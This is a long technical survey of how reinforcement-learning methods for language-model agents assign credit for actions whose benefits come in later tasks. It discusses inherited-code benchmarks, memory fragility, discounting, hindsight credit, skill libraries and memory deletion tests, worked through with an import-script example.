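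In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent succeeded less often on agent-written code than on human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The four models, which also included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, lost an average of 4 points on bug fixes and 8 on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Any one of these figures could be off, since each condition ran once and one benchmark had only 16 tasks that all the models shared. The overall direction is clearer, because the agent did better on the human code in 64% of the 454 cases where the two versions led to different outcomes.

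Patel and colleagues then looked for properties of the inherited code that predicted the failures. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted them, while complexity and length, the usual measures of how hard code is to maintain, mostly did not. A developer who penalised complexity would therefore miss the damage from such changes. For example, an import script that silently skips malformed rows might pass every existing test and then mislead the next agent that has to add a new kind of row.

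### Agents that build on their own code

Newer benchmarks make agents build on their own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 problems in three to eight stages each, for 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent must write a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files, then also in JavaScript and C++, and finally in three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent receives the new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of its earlier reasoning, and it never sees the tests.

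Orlanski and colleagues score each stage in several ways. The strict score requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier stages. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, so a mistake that breaks only those tests does not count again. The core score covers only the core behaviour that the specification spells out. The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, reached 14.8% on the strict score, 28.1% on the isolated score and 66.8% on the core score. No model completed any problem. On average, a stage cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start.

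They also measured the code itself. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

CC counts the independent paths through a function f, and SLOC counts its lines of code. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the open-source projects. Telling agents to avoid bloated code lowered erosion from the start, but in most cases it still rose afterward. These instructions also tended to lower the strict score.

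Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, begin with a real project at some past date and have agents bring it up to the behaviour of a later version, in up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The original release had 100 tasks, each spanning an average of 233 days of the project's history, and the published set now has 226, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026). The progress after each round is

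a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / [n(c\*) − n(c₀)]

where n is the number of tests passed, c is the current code, c₀ the starting code and c\* the later human version. If the agents have left the code worse than they found it, the divisor is n(c₀) instead, so that breaking every working test scores −1. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the N rounds:

e = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, summed over i = 1 to N

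Here γ is at least 1, and values above 1 give later rounds more weight, the reverse of a discount factor. Suppose one agent makes quick progress and then stalls, scoring 0.6 in each of three rounds, while another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1 they tie at 0.6. With γ = 2 the second agent gets 0.73 and the first still gets 0.6.

The weighting changed the ranking of real models. As γ increased, models from OpenAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek fell and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose. Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company.

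Neither benchmark isolates the effect of the earlier code. An agent may do badly at a later stage because it left poor code earlier or because the stage is harder, and a strong agent can score well in late rounds despite poor code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) makes this point about tests that run tasks in sequence. It instead measures the paired change in later agents' performance on the code after developers have accepted an agent's modification. It also finds that tests in which every task starts from developers' code overstate what agents can sustain on their own. In training, a falling score over a sequence suggests a problem but does not show which earlier change to penalise.

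More recent models pass far more tests on some benchmarks, but code that passes tests isn't necessarily good code. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks in a single attempt on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark of advanced programming work. That figure ignores code quality. Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS*, which includes the later Opus 5.5, shows that the best models fail more than 65% of the time on a stricter score that also counts bloat and fit with the project's practices. Both scores are based on the code as submitted, so they don't measure how much harder the next change will be.

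### Luck and task order

An agent that keeps its own memory can also do well or badly depending on what happens early on. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of building memory. Agent Workflow Memory saves the steps of successful attempts, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from both successes and failures. Most tests used GPT-5-mini on three sets of web-browsing tasks, with three complete runs of each set-up. The researchers gave the memory writer the true result of each task, which a deployed agent often would not have.

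Memory made results less repeatable. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

The benefit also depended on the order of the tasks. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised success from 54.8% to 56.3% when the tasks came in their usual order, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The usual order starts with easy tasks, so the agent collects mostly sound lessons first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered success by 4.5 points on average. On a second benchmark, shuffling harmed ReasoningBank much less, though it still hurt Agent Workflow Memory.

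Some of the saved lessons were wrong, and the errors carried over into later tasks. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated travel distances with a formula for the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the trick. The earlier it was saved, the more often the agent used it in later tasks. The agent also saved advice to use programming interfaces it couldn't access. Giving the memory writer the scoring criteria, the browser's error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss, but in both shuffled orders the agent still did worse than with no memory.

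The methods had looked better with weaker models. ReasoningBank originally reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on most of the same WebArena tasks, but GPT-5-mini reached 55.3% on them without memory. A reward calculated for one model can therefore overstate how much a saved lesson will help the next model.

Shared memory also undermines the usual sample-size calculation, which treats each task as a separate observation. One bad lesson can affect hundreds of later tasks, so their results are correlated and each whole run should count as one observation. On the set of 180 tasks, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 points without memory and 3.3 with ReasoningBank. By the formula used for the import script, detecting a gain of 1.5 points would take about 53 complete runs with memory and 53 without, although standard deviations based on three runs are very rough. Developers who score a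 memory method on one run in the usual order could easily reward it for a gain that becomes a loss when users send their tasks in a different order.

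## Passing reward back from later tasks

A measured saving changes an agent's behavior only if the actions that produced it get credit for it. The most direct way to give them credit is to lengthen the episode, so that developers score the import repair and the 50 later imports together. If every minute counts equally, an attempt that includes the repair scores 80 points more than one that does not. But developers seldom count every minute equally, and chance variation in each of the 51 imports also affects the total.

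### How discounting shrinks the savings

Suppose developers apply a discount factor γ for each task of delay. A minute saved on the k-th later import then counts for γᵏ minutes now, and the repair is worth

V = 2(γ + γ² + … + γ⁵⁰) − 20

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the 50 savings are worth about 35 minutes and the repair is worthwhile, but at 0.90 they are worth only about 18 minutes and it isn't. More imports would not change the result at 0.90, because even an endless series of 2-minute savings would be worth only 18 minutes. The repair breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.91.

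Training code often applies the factor to each action instead of each task. If an import takes 30 actions, a factor of 0.99 per action amounts to 0.74 per task, and the total value of the 50 savings falls to less than 6 minutes. To get 0.95 per task, developers would need about 0.998 per action.

Some discounting is justified. If there is a 5% chance before each import that the company abandons the file format, the expected saving falls by 5% per task and 0.95 is the right factor. But developers also discount to keep the training signal steady, since distant rewards depend on many things besides the action. A factor chosen for that reason undervalues any repair whose savings are reliable. Removing the discount counts those savings in full, but it also adds all the noise from later tasks to the training signal and gives the agent a stake in whatever else happens in those tasks.

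### One score for many actions

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty of credit assignment as separating lucky outcomes from those caused by good decisions. This gets harder as the problem grows, because each action then affects a smaller part of the result.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the common method of comparing several attempts at the same task, gives every action in an attempt the same credit. That credit is the attempt's score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

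Suppose again that import times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and that each import takes 30 actions. The total time for 51 imports then has a standard deviation of about 71 minutes, and more than 1,500 actions receive the same score. If one attempt in a group of eight includes the repair, its expected advantage over the average of the others is 80 minutes, with a standard error of about 76. The repair will therefore look harmful in roughly one group in seven. When the repair looks helpful, training also reinforces everything else the agent did in that attempt, such as a pointless search during the fortieth import.

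Developers can remove some of the noise by ignoring rewards that came before an action, since the action cannot have caused them. This helps with the search in the fortieth import, but hardly at all with the repair, which comes before nearly all the rewards. The errors also average out over many groups, but each group takes 408 imports, or about 200 hours of agent time.

### Redistributing the total

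An older idea is to keep the total score the same but change when the agent receives it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with someone who repairs and sells pocket watches and wants to know whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The delivery costs come only later, but if the repairer adds the average delivery cost to the bill at the time of the repair, a simple average over past repairs gives the answer.

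To do this for an agent, developers collect finished episodes and train a second neural network to predict the return, meaning the episode's total reward, from the record so far. The network makes a new prediction Ĝ after every step, and each step earns the change in the prediction:

r̃ₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

In the import example, 51 imports at 30 minutes each take 1,530 minutes, so a well-trained network would start by predicting about −1,530. Once the record shows a finished repair, the prediction should rise to −1,450, because the repair takes 20 minutes and saves 100. The repair therefore earns 80 points straight away. A later import that takes exactly the expected 28 minutes earns nothing, and one that takes 33 earns −5, which doesn't affect the reward for the repair or for other imports.

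If the first prediction counts as the first change, all the changes add up to the final prediction. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives this sum but notes that it only approximates the true return, since the final prediction can be slightly off. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing reward within each episode leaves the best policies unchanged if the episode's total reward stays the same. They also prove that temporal-difference methods, which correct each estimate using the next one, can need exponentially more updates as the delay grows. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than these methods. It also raised Atari scores, most clearly in games with delayed rewards.

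The hard part is now training the predictor. It needs enough episodes with and without the repair to learn the 80-minute difference, and if the agent mostly makes repairs when the files are easy, the repair will get credit for the easy files. The repair may also get no credit at all. If the record includes a running total of minutes, the predictor can use that total alone to predict the return near the end, without any link to what caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. The version in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* takes as input the agent's actions and the changes from one state to the next, instead of the full states, and penalises errors at every step as well as at the end.

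*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The model itself serves as the predictor. RREDCoT splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, calculates the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer and a reference solution. Segments that raise these probabilities get more of the reward. Starting from the same small model, RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five mathematics tests and did slightly worse on the fifth. It scored 90.8% against GRPO's 85.0% on the 2024 AIME competition, but an AIME test set has only 30 questions, so the gap is less than two questions. Training also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing.

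Other methods don't need a reference solution. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one called RED, which uses the internal activity of the model that gave a score to estimate the share due to each token (a word or piece of a word). But like the method that needs a reference solution, RED divides up the score of a single response. For the import repair, someone would first have to produce a score that includes the later imports, and nobody can write a reference solution for 50 files that have not arrived.

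### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work backwards. They compare how often the agent takes an action in general with how often it turns out to have taken that action when a certain outcome followed:

ρ = h(a | x, y) / π(a | x)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation x, and h is the probability that it took a, given that it later reached state y.

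Suppose the agent repairs the script in 10% of attempts. The tenth later import runs without an error in 90% of attempts with the repair and 20% of those without it. Overall, 27% of attempts lead to an error-free import, and a third of these include the repair, so the repair's ratio is 0.33 / 0.10, or about 3.3. If the agent renames a log file in half of all attempts and in half of those that lead to an error-free import, the ratio for renaming is 1.

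Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the average of all later rewards, each multiplied by its ratio and by the usual discount. If an error-free import earns 1 point, nothing else earns a reward and there is no discount, then the repair is worth 0.27 × 3.33 = 0.9, which is the success rate after a repair. The average includes attempts in which the agent did something else, so a single attempt can help estimate the value of every action. To compare an action with the agent's usual behaviour, the method weights each later reward by ρ − 1. Renaming the log file then gets no credit or blame, however much the import times vary.

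The hindsight ratio is well suited to lasting improvements because it does not favour actions for being recent. Many methods use time as a stand-in for relevance and give the most credit to the most recent actions, so they would favour whatever the agent did just before the tenth import over a repair it made ten tasks earlier.

h is hard to estimate. According to *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers had demonstrated the original method only on very simple problems whose states could all be listed in a table. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the original method trains a separate model over all possible actions. For a language-model agent, almost any text can be an action.

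*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does without the separate model. After a successful attempt, the researchers add the outcome to the agent's prompt and calculate the probability that the agent now assigns to each action it took. They divide this by the average over all the actions in the attempt and use the result to adjust the usual GRPO credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The extra calculation took about 8% of training time. GiGPO, a rival method that compares attempts passing through the same state, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so finer credit clearly helped, but the hindsight calculation added little beyond GiGPO.

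The calculation also departs from the theorem by dividing by the average over the attempt instead of the action's original probability, so a routine action that the agent would have taken anyway can get extra credit. A bigger problem for lasting improvements is that the outcome in the prompt is the end of the current task. On WebShop, agents trained this way took about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, as actions that contributed little to the purchase became rarer. The import repair would probably become rarer too. To credit it, developers would have to include the later imports in the outcome.

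### When the model that acted is gone

If the company waits for 50 real imports, the result may arrive weeks after the repair. By then, developers may have updated the agent's weights many times, but the usual training formulas assume that the model being updated is the one that acted.

The standard correction is to multiply each old attempt by an importance weight, the probability of its actions under the new model divided by their probability under the old one. For text, this is a product over all the tokens:

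w = Π [π_new(token) / π_old(token)]

Small changes in the model can make this product very large or very small. If the new model gives each token of a 1,000-token repair a probability 1% higher, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. The weights average exactly 1 over everything the old model might have written, so a weight of 21,000 must be very rare and most others are close to zero. A batch of old attempts will usually contain almost no usable signal, and occasionally one attempt will outweigh all the rest.

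Most current methods apply a separate ratio to each token instead of multiplying the ratios together, and they limit a ratio's effect once it leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. In the example, every ratio is 1.01, so none reaches the limit and the update stays small. But this approximation holds only while the two models behave similarly, and developers normally use it on attempts that are a few updates old. Weeks of training could change the new model far too much for the approximation to hold.

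Developers can also improve an agent without changing its weights. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps a record of situations, actions and the returns that followed. When a similar situation comes up, the system looks up the old returns and raises the probability of actions that did better than average. On the WebArena web-browsing tasks, this raised average success from 35.6% to about 47% over five successive tries at each task. Each stored return still covers only one episode, and another model assigns the reward for each step. But a developer could easily add a late result by correcting the return recorded for the repair, without retraining.

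Neither approach accounts for changes in the model that does the later tasks. Several successive models may run the 50 imports, and a stronger one might have handled the broken script without losing 2 minutes. The savings are then measured across a mixture of models, some of which no longer exist. One way to avoid all these problems is to run the later tasks during training, before the weights change.

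### SAGE: rewarding skills that get reused

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, with a method called SAGE. They trained and tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify and Gmail, in which the agent works by writing code. AppWorld's 750 tasks are grouped into scenarios, each containing three tasks with very similar instructions. In one scenario, the agent has to message certain relatives or roommates who have no account with a payment service. A SAGE agent writes a function for each part of a task, runs it, and saves it as a skill if there is no error.

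In training, the agent does two tasks from the same scenario in a row and keeps its skills from the first for the second. Let r¹ and r² be the ordinary scores for the two tasks, from 0 to 1. Let U be 1 if the second task uses a skill from the first, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

R¹ = r¹ + 1[r¹ = 1] · 1[r² = 1] · U

R² = r² + 1[r² = 1] · U

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The actions in the first task therefore earn an extra point if both tasks succeed and the second one uses a skill from the first. Each attempt in a group builds its own library, so a good skill can set one attempt apart from the others. The researchers update the weights once per batch, after both tasks, which avoids the stale-policy problem.

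Before this training, they had the model, Qwen2.5-32B, imitate 1,129 successful examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried two other rewards. One used only r¹ and r², and the other gave both tasks an extra point whenever both succeeded, with or without a shared skill. The results on the 168 tasks of the normal test set were:

| Training | Single tasks solved | Whole scenarios solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
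|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no skill library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, no skill library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, task scores only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| SAGE, extra point if both tasks succeed | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |
| SAGE, extra point for successful reuse | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| Same model, library emptied for the test | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

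Wang and colleagues emphasise that SAGE used 59% fewer tokens than GRPO. The imitation stage seems to account for this saving, since GRPO after imitation (second row) used even fewer tokens. The gain in whole scenarios is better evidence for SAGE, because imitation did not improve that score under GRPO.

When the reward is only the task scores, actions in the first task get no credit for what happens in the second. The other two rewards do give such credit, but the agent trained with an extra point for completing both tasks used skills the least of the three. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training, agents often completed both tasks without sharing a skill, so the extra point reinforced working without skills. The agent trained with the reuse reward solved 4 to 5 percentage points more scenarios than either of the others, a difference of two or three of the 56 test scenarios. Each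 figure averages three test runs of one trained model, so the spread between separate training runs is unknown.

Emptying the skill library separates what the agent learned in its weights from what it saved as skills. Success on single tasks barely changed, so nearly all of that ability was in the weights. Success on whole scenarios fell from 60.7% to 54.8%, although the agent solved only about one task fewer out of 168. The library therefore prevented few failures, and mostly concentrated them in fewer scenarios, as expected if the three tasks in a scenario share a function and so tend to succeed or fail together. The library reduced effort more clearly, since the average number of steps per task rose from 12.1 to 16.0 without it. The first task in each scenario starts with no skills anyway, so the library probably saved almost 6 steps on each of the other two.

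The reward is based on successful reuse rather than on that saving, and the second task might have succeeded just as quickly without the skill. If the agent wrote a helper function for the import and called it again in the next one, it would get the full bonus whether the function saved 2 minutes or wasted 5. If it repaired the company's script in place, it might get no bonus, because the next import would not call a saved skill. Wang and colleagues found that the reuse reward made agents use skills much more often than the other two rewards did, but that tasks that used a skill succeeded at a similar rate under all three. To reward a measured gain, developers would have to run the second task both with and without the skill and base the reward on the difference.

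The chains are also short, and their tasks are very similar. In a chain of two, a reward based on minutes would penalise the import repair, because it takes 20 minutes and would save only 2 minutes on the one later task. The reuse bonus avoids this by giving the same reward for any skill that works once. In the version for longer chains, a task still earns at most one point for its skills, so a skill that helps one later task earns as much as a skill that helps fifty.

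Longer chains did not help in practice. With three tasks in a row, success on whole scenarios fell to 54.8%, and the agent used 2,585 tokens per task. Wang and colleagues give two likely reasons. Most skills came from the first task, so later tasks earned rewards mainly for using those skills. The libraries also differed more from each other after each task, which made comparisons within a group noisier.

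Finding the right skill was easy in this test because the agent received only skills from the same scenario. When the system had to search for skills by comparing task instructions, SAGE still solved about 60% of scenarios, but AppWorld instructions within a scenario are nearly identical. When it searched using the skills themselves, the figure fell to 56.0%. An agent that repairs an import script in March would have to make the repair available for tasks in June that may be worded quite differently.

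### RetroAgent and SkillForge

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, have the agent review each attempt afterwards. It estimates what share of the task it completed, predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and writes a lesson for future use. The estimate φ leads to an extra reward:

R_int = max(0, φ − Φ)

Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on the same task. If that rate is 0.5 and the agent rates its own progress at 0.7, it earns an extra reward of 0.2 even if the attempt failed. Once the group average reaches 0.75, the same progress earns no extra reward. This is meant to encourage promising failures without repeatedly rewarding the same partial success.

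With a 7-billion-parameter model, RetroAgent solved 82.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.9% for GRPO, and 38.3% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban, compared with 11.2% for GRPO. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lessons for the WebShop test, success fell only to 77.1%, so most of the gain was in the model's weights, as with SAGE.

Part of the gain came from discounting. Zhang and colleagues give every step the attempt's full reward and then add up the discounted rewards. This change alone raised GRPO from 66.9% to 74.7%, and the progress reward brought it to 79.7%. As written, the formula gives a ten-step success a higher total than a five-step one, which is backwards for an agent meant to save time. Every action in an attempt also still shares one score.

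RetroAgent uses later results to rank the lessons. Each lesson starts with a usefulness score of 0.5, which moves towards the success rate of the attempts that retrieve it. The system favours lessons that are relevant, high-scoring or rarely tried. Without the preference for rarely tried lessons, adding lessons to GRPO with discounting lowered success from 74.7% to about 70%, although results varied a great deal between runs. Success rose to 78.6% when that preference was included.

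The agent that writes a lesson gets no reward when the lesson helps later. In the version that also trains the review, the agent gets a reward for correctly predicting whether its attempt succeeded. The lesson is part of the same text as the prediction, so training reinforces it whenever the prediction is correct, whether or not the lesson ever helps. SAGE does reward the agent for functions it wrote, but only if they are used in the next task.

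A later system, SkillForge (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also tracks what happens after each use of a skill. The agent starts with only a list of skill names and short descriptions and must request a skill to read it in full, so every use leaves a record. A stronger model writes the skills and revises those that seem to be failing. The agent is rewarded only for success on the current task, so it learns when to request a skill but not how to write one. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, SkillForge solved 83.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.7% for SkillRL, an earlier system that only adds skills.

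In tests with a different, 4-billion-parameter model, SkillForge solved 44.6% of single AppWorld tasks. It solved 36.3% without tracking when the agent used a skill and how the task turned out, and 34.5% with no skill library. When the prompt included the full skills, so the agent did not have to request them, it solved 33.3%. On this benchmark, the library helped little without the tracking.

SkillForge chooses skills for review by the score

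(1 − p) · (1 − 0.5ⁿᐟʰ)

where p is the recent success rate of attempts that used the skill, n is the number of uses, and h controls how quickly evidence builds up. Like RetroAgent's usefulness score, it has no baseline. Suppose h is 10 and the agent has used two skills 20 times each. One raises success on difficult imports from 20% to 40%, and its review score is 0.45. The other lowers success on easy imports from 95% to 90%, and its score is 0.075. The stronger model would review the helpful skill first and might never get to the harmful one. RetroAgent already has much of what it would need to avoid this mistake, because half of the attempts in each training group run without any lessons, but it does not subtract their success rate when it scores a lesson.

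## Testing stored knowledge by removing it

RetroAgent and SkillForge lack a baseline, but a baseline for a stored note can be easy to obtain. A developer can delete the note, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this deletion test into a training reward for an agent that keeps notes on long conversations.

The agent reads a conversation turn by turn. At each turn it can write a new memory entry, merge the information into an existing entry, or skip, which adds up to about 37 decisions in a session. An exam then tests the memory. For each question, a search retrieves the ten closest entries, and a separate model answers from them and lists the entries it used. The exam score alone is a poor reward because it is a single score for all 37 decisions. Also, in nearly half of the groups of attempts, every attempt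 got the same score, so the agent had nothing to learn from those groups.

For each suitable question, Jia and colleagues therefore delete one entry that the answer cited, repeat the search and ask again. The entry's credit is

u = right × (0.3 · retrieved + 0.3 · cited + 0.4 · flips) − wrong × cited × cures

Each term is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the original answer. "Flips" means the deletion made a right answer wrong, and "cures" means it made a wrong answer right.

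Suppose an agent keeps notes about the files it imports, and one note records that a supplier in Leeds writes the day before the month. When asked about the date 03/04, the answering model retrieves and cites that note and correctly gives 3 April. Without the note, it answers 4 March. The note scores 1.0: 0.3 for being retrieved, 0.3 for being cited, and 0.4 because the model needed it to answer correctly. If a second note had recorded the same fact, the model would have answered correctly without the first, which would then have scored 0.6. A note about the supplier's opening hours that is retrieved but not cited scores 0.3, and a note that is not retrieved scores 0. If an outdated note about the currency leads to a wrong answer, and the model answers correctly without it, the note scores −1.0.

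An entry used by several questions gets its highest positive score, not the sum of its scores, and any penalty counts separately. The agent therefore can't raise an entry's credit by making it turn up everywhere. But a note that settles 50 questions also gets no more credit than a note that settles one, even though the import repair's value comes entirely from its 50 uses.

### Notes that need no test

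In principle, each entry should get its difference reward, which is the result with the entry minus the result without it. Computing this would take a separate replay for every entry, but the retrieval logs make most of these replays unnecessary. If no search returned an entry, whether for an exam question or for a merge, the entry never appeared in a prompt. Removing it would leave every prompt unchanged, so its difference reward is exactly zero.

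On LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations with questions about them, this rule covered 74.6% of entries. Jia and colleagues tested the rule by deleting those entries, which changed accuracy by 0.1 points, a difference they attribute to noise in the grading. Deleting the 18.2% of entries that searches had retrieved but no answer had cited lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and deleting the 7.2% that answers had cited lowered it by 12.4 points.

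The rule holds only if the agent can reach its memory solely through search. If the agent also saw a list of its notes, an unread note could still affect what it did. The zero also applies only to the questions asked so far, so a note about the year-end import would score zero for eleven months.

Frequent retrieval is much weaker evidence that a memory is useful than a lack of retrieval is that it is useless. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out that retrieval counts cannot separate a memory that helps from one that just comes up often. Citations are better evidence. In 154 trial deletions, the answering model had cited every entry whose removal broke an answer, but about a third of the entries it cited made no difference when removed.

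### Questions with a single source

Ordinary questions suit deletion tests badly because people repeat themselves. When Jia and colleagues removed the turn that held the evidence for a real LoCoMo question, the share of wrong answers rose only from 1.3% to 5.2%. Detecting a difference of 3.9 points when the grading has an error rate of 5% takes

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.039² ≈ 340

repetitions, where the two values of 1.645 limit false alarms to 5% and missed effects to 5%.

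The researchers therefore had a model generate probe questions, each based on one turn of the conversation. A probe passed only if the answering model failed without the conversation, succeeded with that turn alone, and failed with everything except that turn. Between 51% and 59% of probes passed. Removing the turn then made 98.7% of answers wrong, so a single test was enough. When they trained with real questions only, deletion tests covered just 3% of the agent's decisions, and final accuracy was 4.9 points lower.

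### What the deletion tests added

The trained agent was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. It took notes on five conversations it had not seen before, and a model using those notes answered 77.5% of 975 questions correctly. The same model scored 65.1% with notes from the agent's teacher, a prompted commercial model whose examples the agent had first imitated. Mem0, the strongest outside system tested, reached 74.7% but gave the answering model eight times as much text.

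Jia and colleagues also trained the agent with simpler rewards, on LoCoMo and on a second benchmark, LongMemEval:

| Reward | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score only | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| Also credit for retrieval and citation, up to 0.6 | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Also deletion tests | 77.5% | 79.0% |

The second design also added a critic, a model that predicts how useful a decision will be, trained partly on earlier deletion tests. The first and second designs therefore differ in several ways, while the second and third differ only in the deletion tests during training. In one control, the researchers gave the same number of top scores to randomly chosen cited entries, and LoCoMo accuracy was 70.5%, so the gain depended on identifying which entries mattered.

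Training on the exam score alone levelled off at 64.0% on the development conversation after 9,600 attempts. With deletion tests, the agent passed that level after about 120 attempts. The tests roughly doubled the cost of each exam, but a full training run still took fewer than half as many calls to the commercial model. The agent beat Mem0 on all five test conversations, but five is a very small sample. The result on LongMemEval's 400 separate questions is statistically firmer.

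Deletion tests cannot cover skips, which leave no entry to delete and made up about 30 of the 37 decisions in a session. Jia and colleagues penalise a skip when a later question about that turn gets a wrong answer, and otherwise rely on the critic. Without the critic, accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

### Duplicates

When the researchers deleted a cited entry during training, the answer became wrong only 68% of the time. In most of the other cases, another entry held the same fact. Each copy then looks unnecessary, like the two overlapping repairs in the import example, and a clean-up rule that removed every entry failing this test would remove all the copies. The cap of 0.6 gives such entries some credit, but the formula doesn't account for harmful duplicates in the same way. If two notes give the same wrong date format, deleting either one leaves the answer wrong, so neither gets the penalty.

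*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that in such cases the Shapley value assigns half of the harm to each note. The system estimates Shapley values by adding the retrieved memories in random orders. It then hides the worst ones for the current question but doesn't erase them, because a note that misleads on one question may be essential for another. Hiding them restored correct results in 82.3% of cases, 25.5 percentage points more than single deletions did.

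A less resource-intensive approach is to test each memory alongside different sets of other memories, from none to as many as fit in the prompt. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,041 such tests on simulated household tasks, and 86.9% showed no measurable effect. Memories mattered most just after the agent had made a mistake. Whether a memory helped was almost unrelated to how closely its content matched the current situation. A model trained on these results predicted usefulness on new tasks only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.22, but choosing memories by its predictions raised success to 86.6%, from 65.7% with keyword search. The best rival method reached 82.8%, or five fewer tasks out of 134.

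### Having a note and writing it

A deletion test measures how much an existing entry helps. Writing the entry may have helped less, because the agent might have recorded the same fact later anyway. In the case where a maintainer would have repaired the import script after 15 imports, restoring the broken script at the fortieth import would still add 2 minutes. The agent would get credit for saving those 2 minutes, although the fortieth import would have been fast without its repair.

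To measure this gap, Jia and colleagues took 300 of the agent's decisions, replaced each with a skip and replayed everything that followed. The entry credit had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the replay results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The credit was too high in 12% of cases, because a later merge made up for the missing entry, and too low in 7%, because the entry had given later merges something to attach to. Using the replay results would have reversed the direction of training for 8.7% of the decisions. The entry credit is a good substitute for the 300 replays overall, but it is not accurate enough to settle individual cases.

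Agreement was lower for merges (0.61) than for new entries (0.78). Every decision that contributed to an entry receives the entry's full credit, so merging a trivial fact into a valuable entry earns as much credit as writing the valuable part. The trained agent merged heavily, with 6.1 versions per entry compared with the teacher's 1.4. When the credit was divided by the number of versions, the agent still had 5.4 versions per entry, with an accuracy of 77.0%, so it was not merging only to collect shared credit.

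Two other methods credit the edit more directly. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) tests the old and new versions of each rewritten memory on the same later questions and rewards only the difference. If the old version yields eight correct answers out of ten and the new one yields nine, the rewrite gets credit for one. *HiMPO* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Neither method replays the agent's later decisions, so both would credit a rewrite the agent would soon have made anyway.

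### Questions nobody has asked yet

Probe questions come from the same conversations as the notes, so they test whether the agent can recover a fact, but not whether anyone will need it. A note of the Leeds supplier's fax number could earn the full 1.0 from a probe about it, even if nobody ever needs the number. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing real training questions into the exams, but those questions also resemble the ones in the final test.

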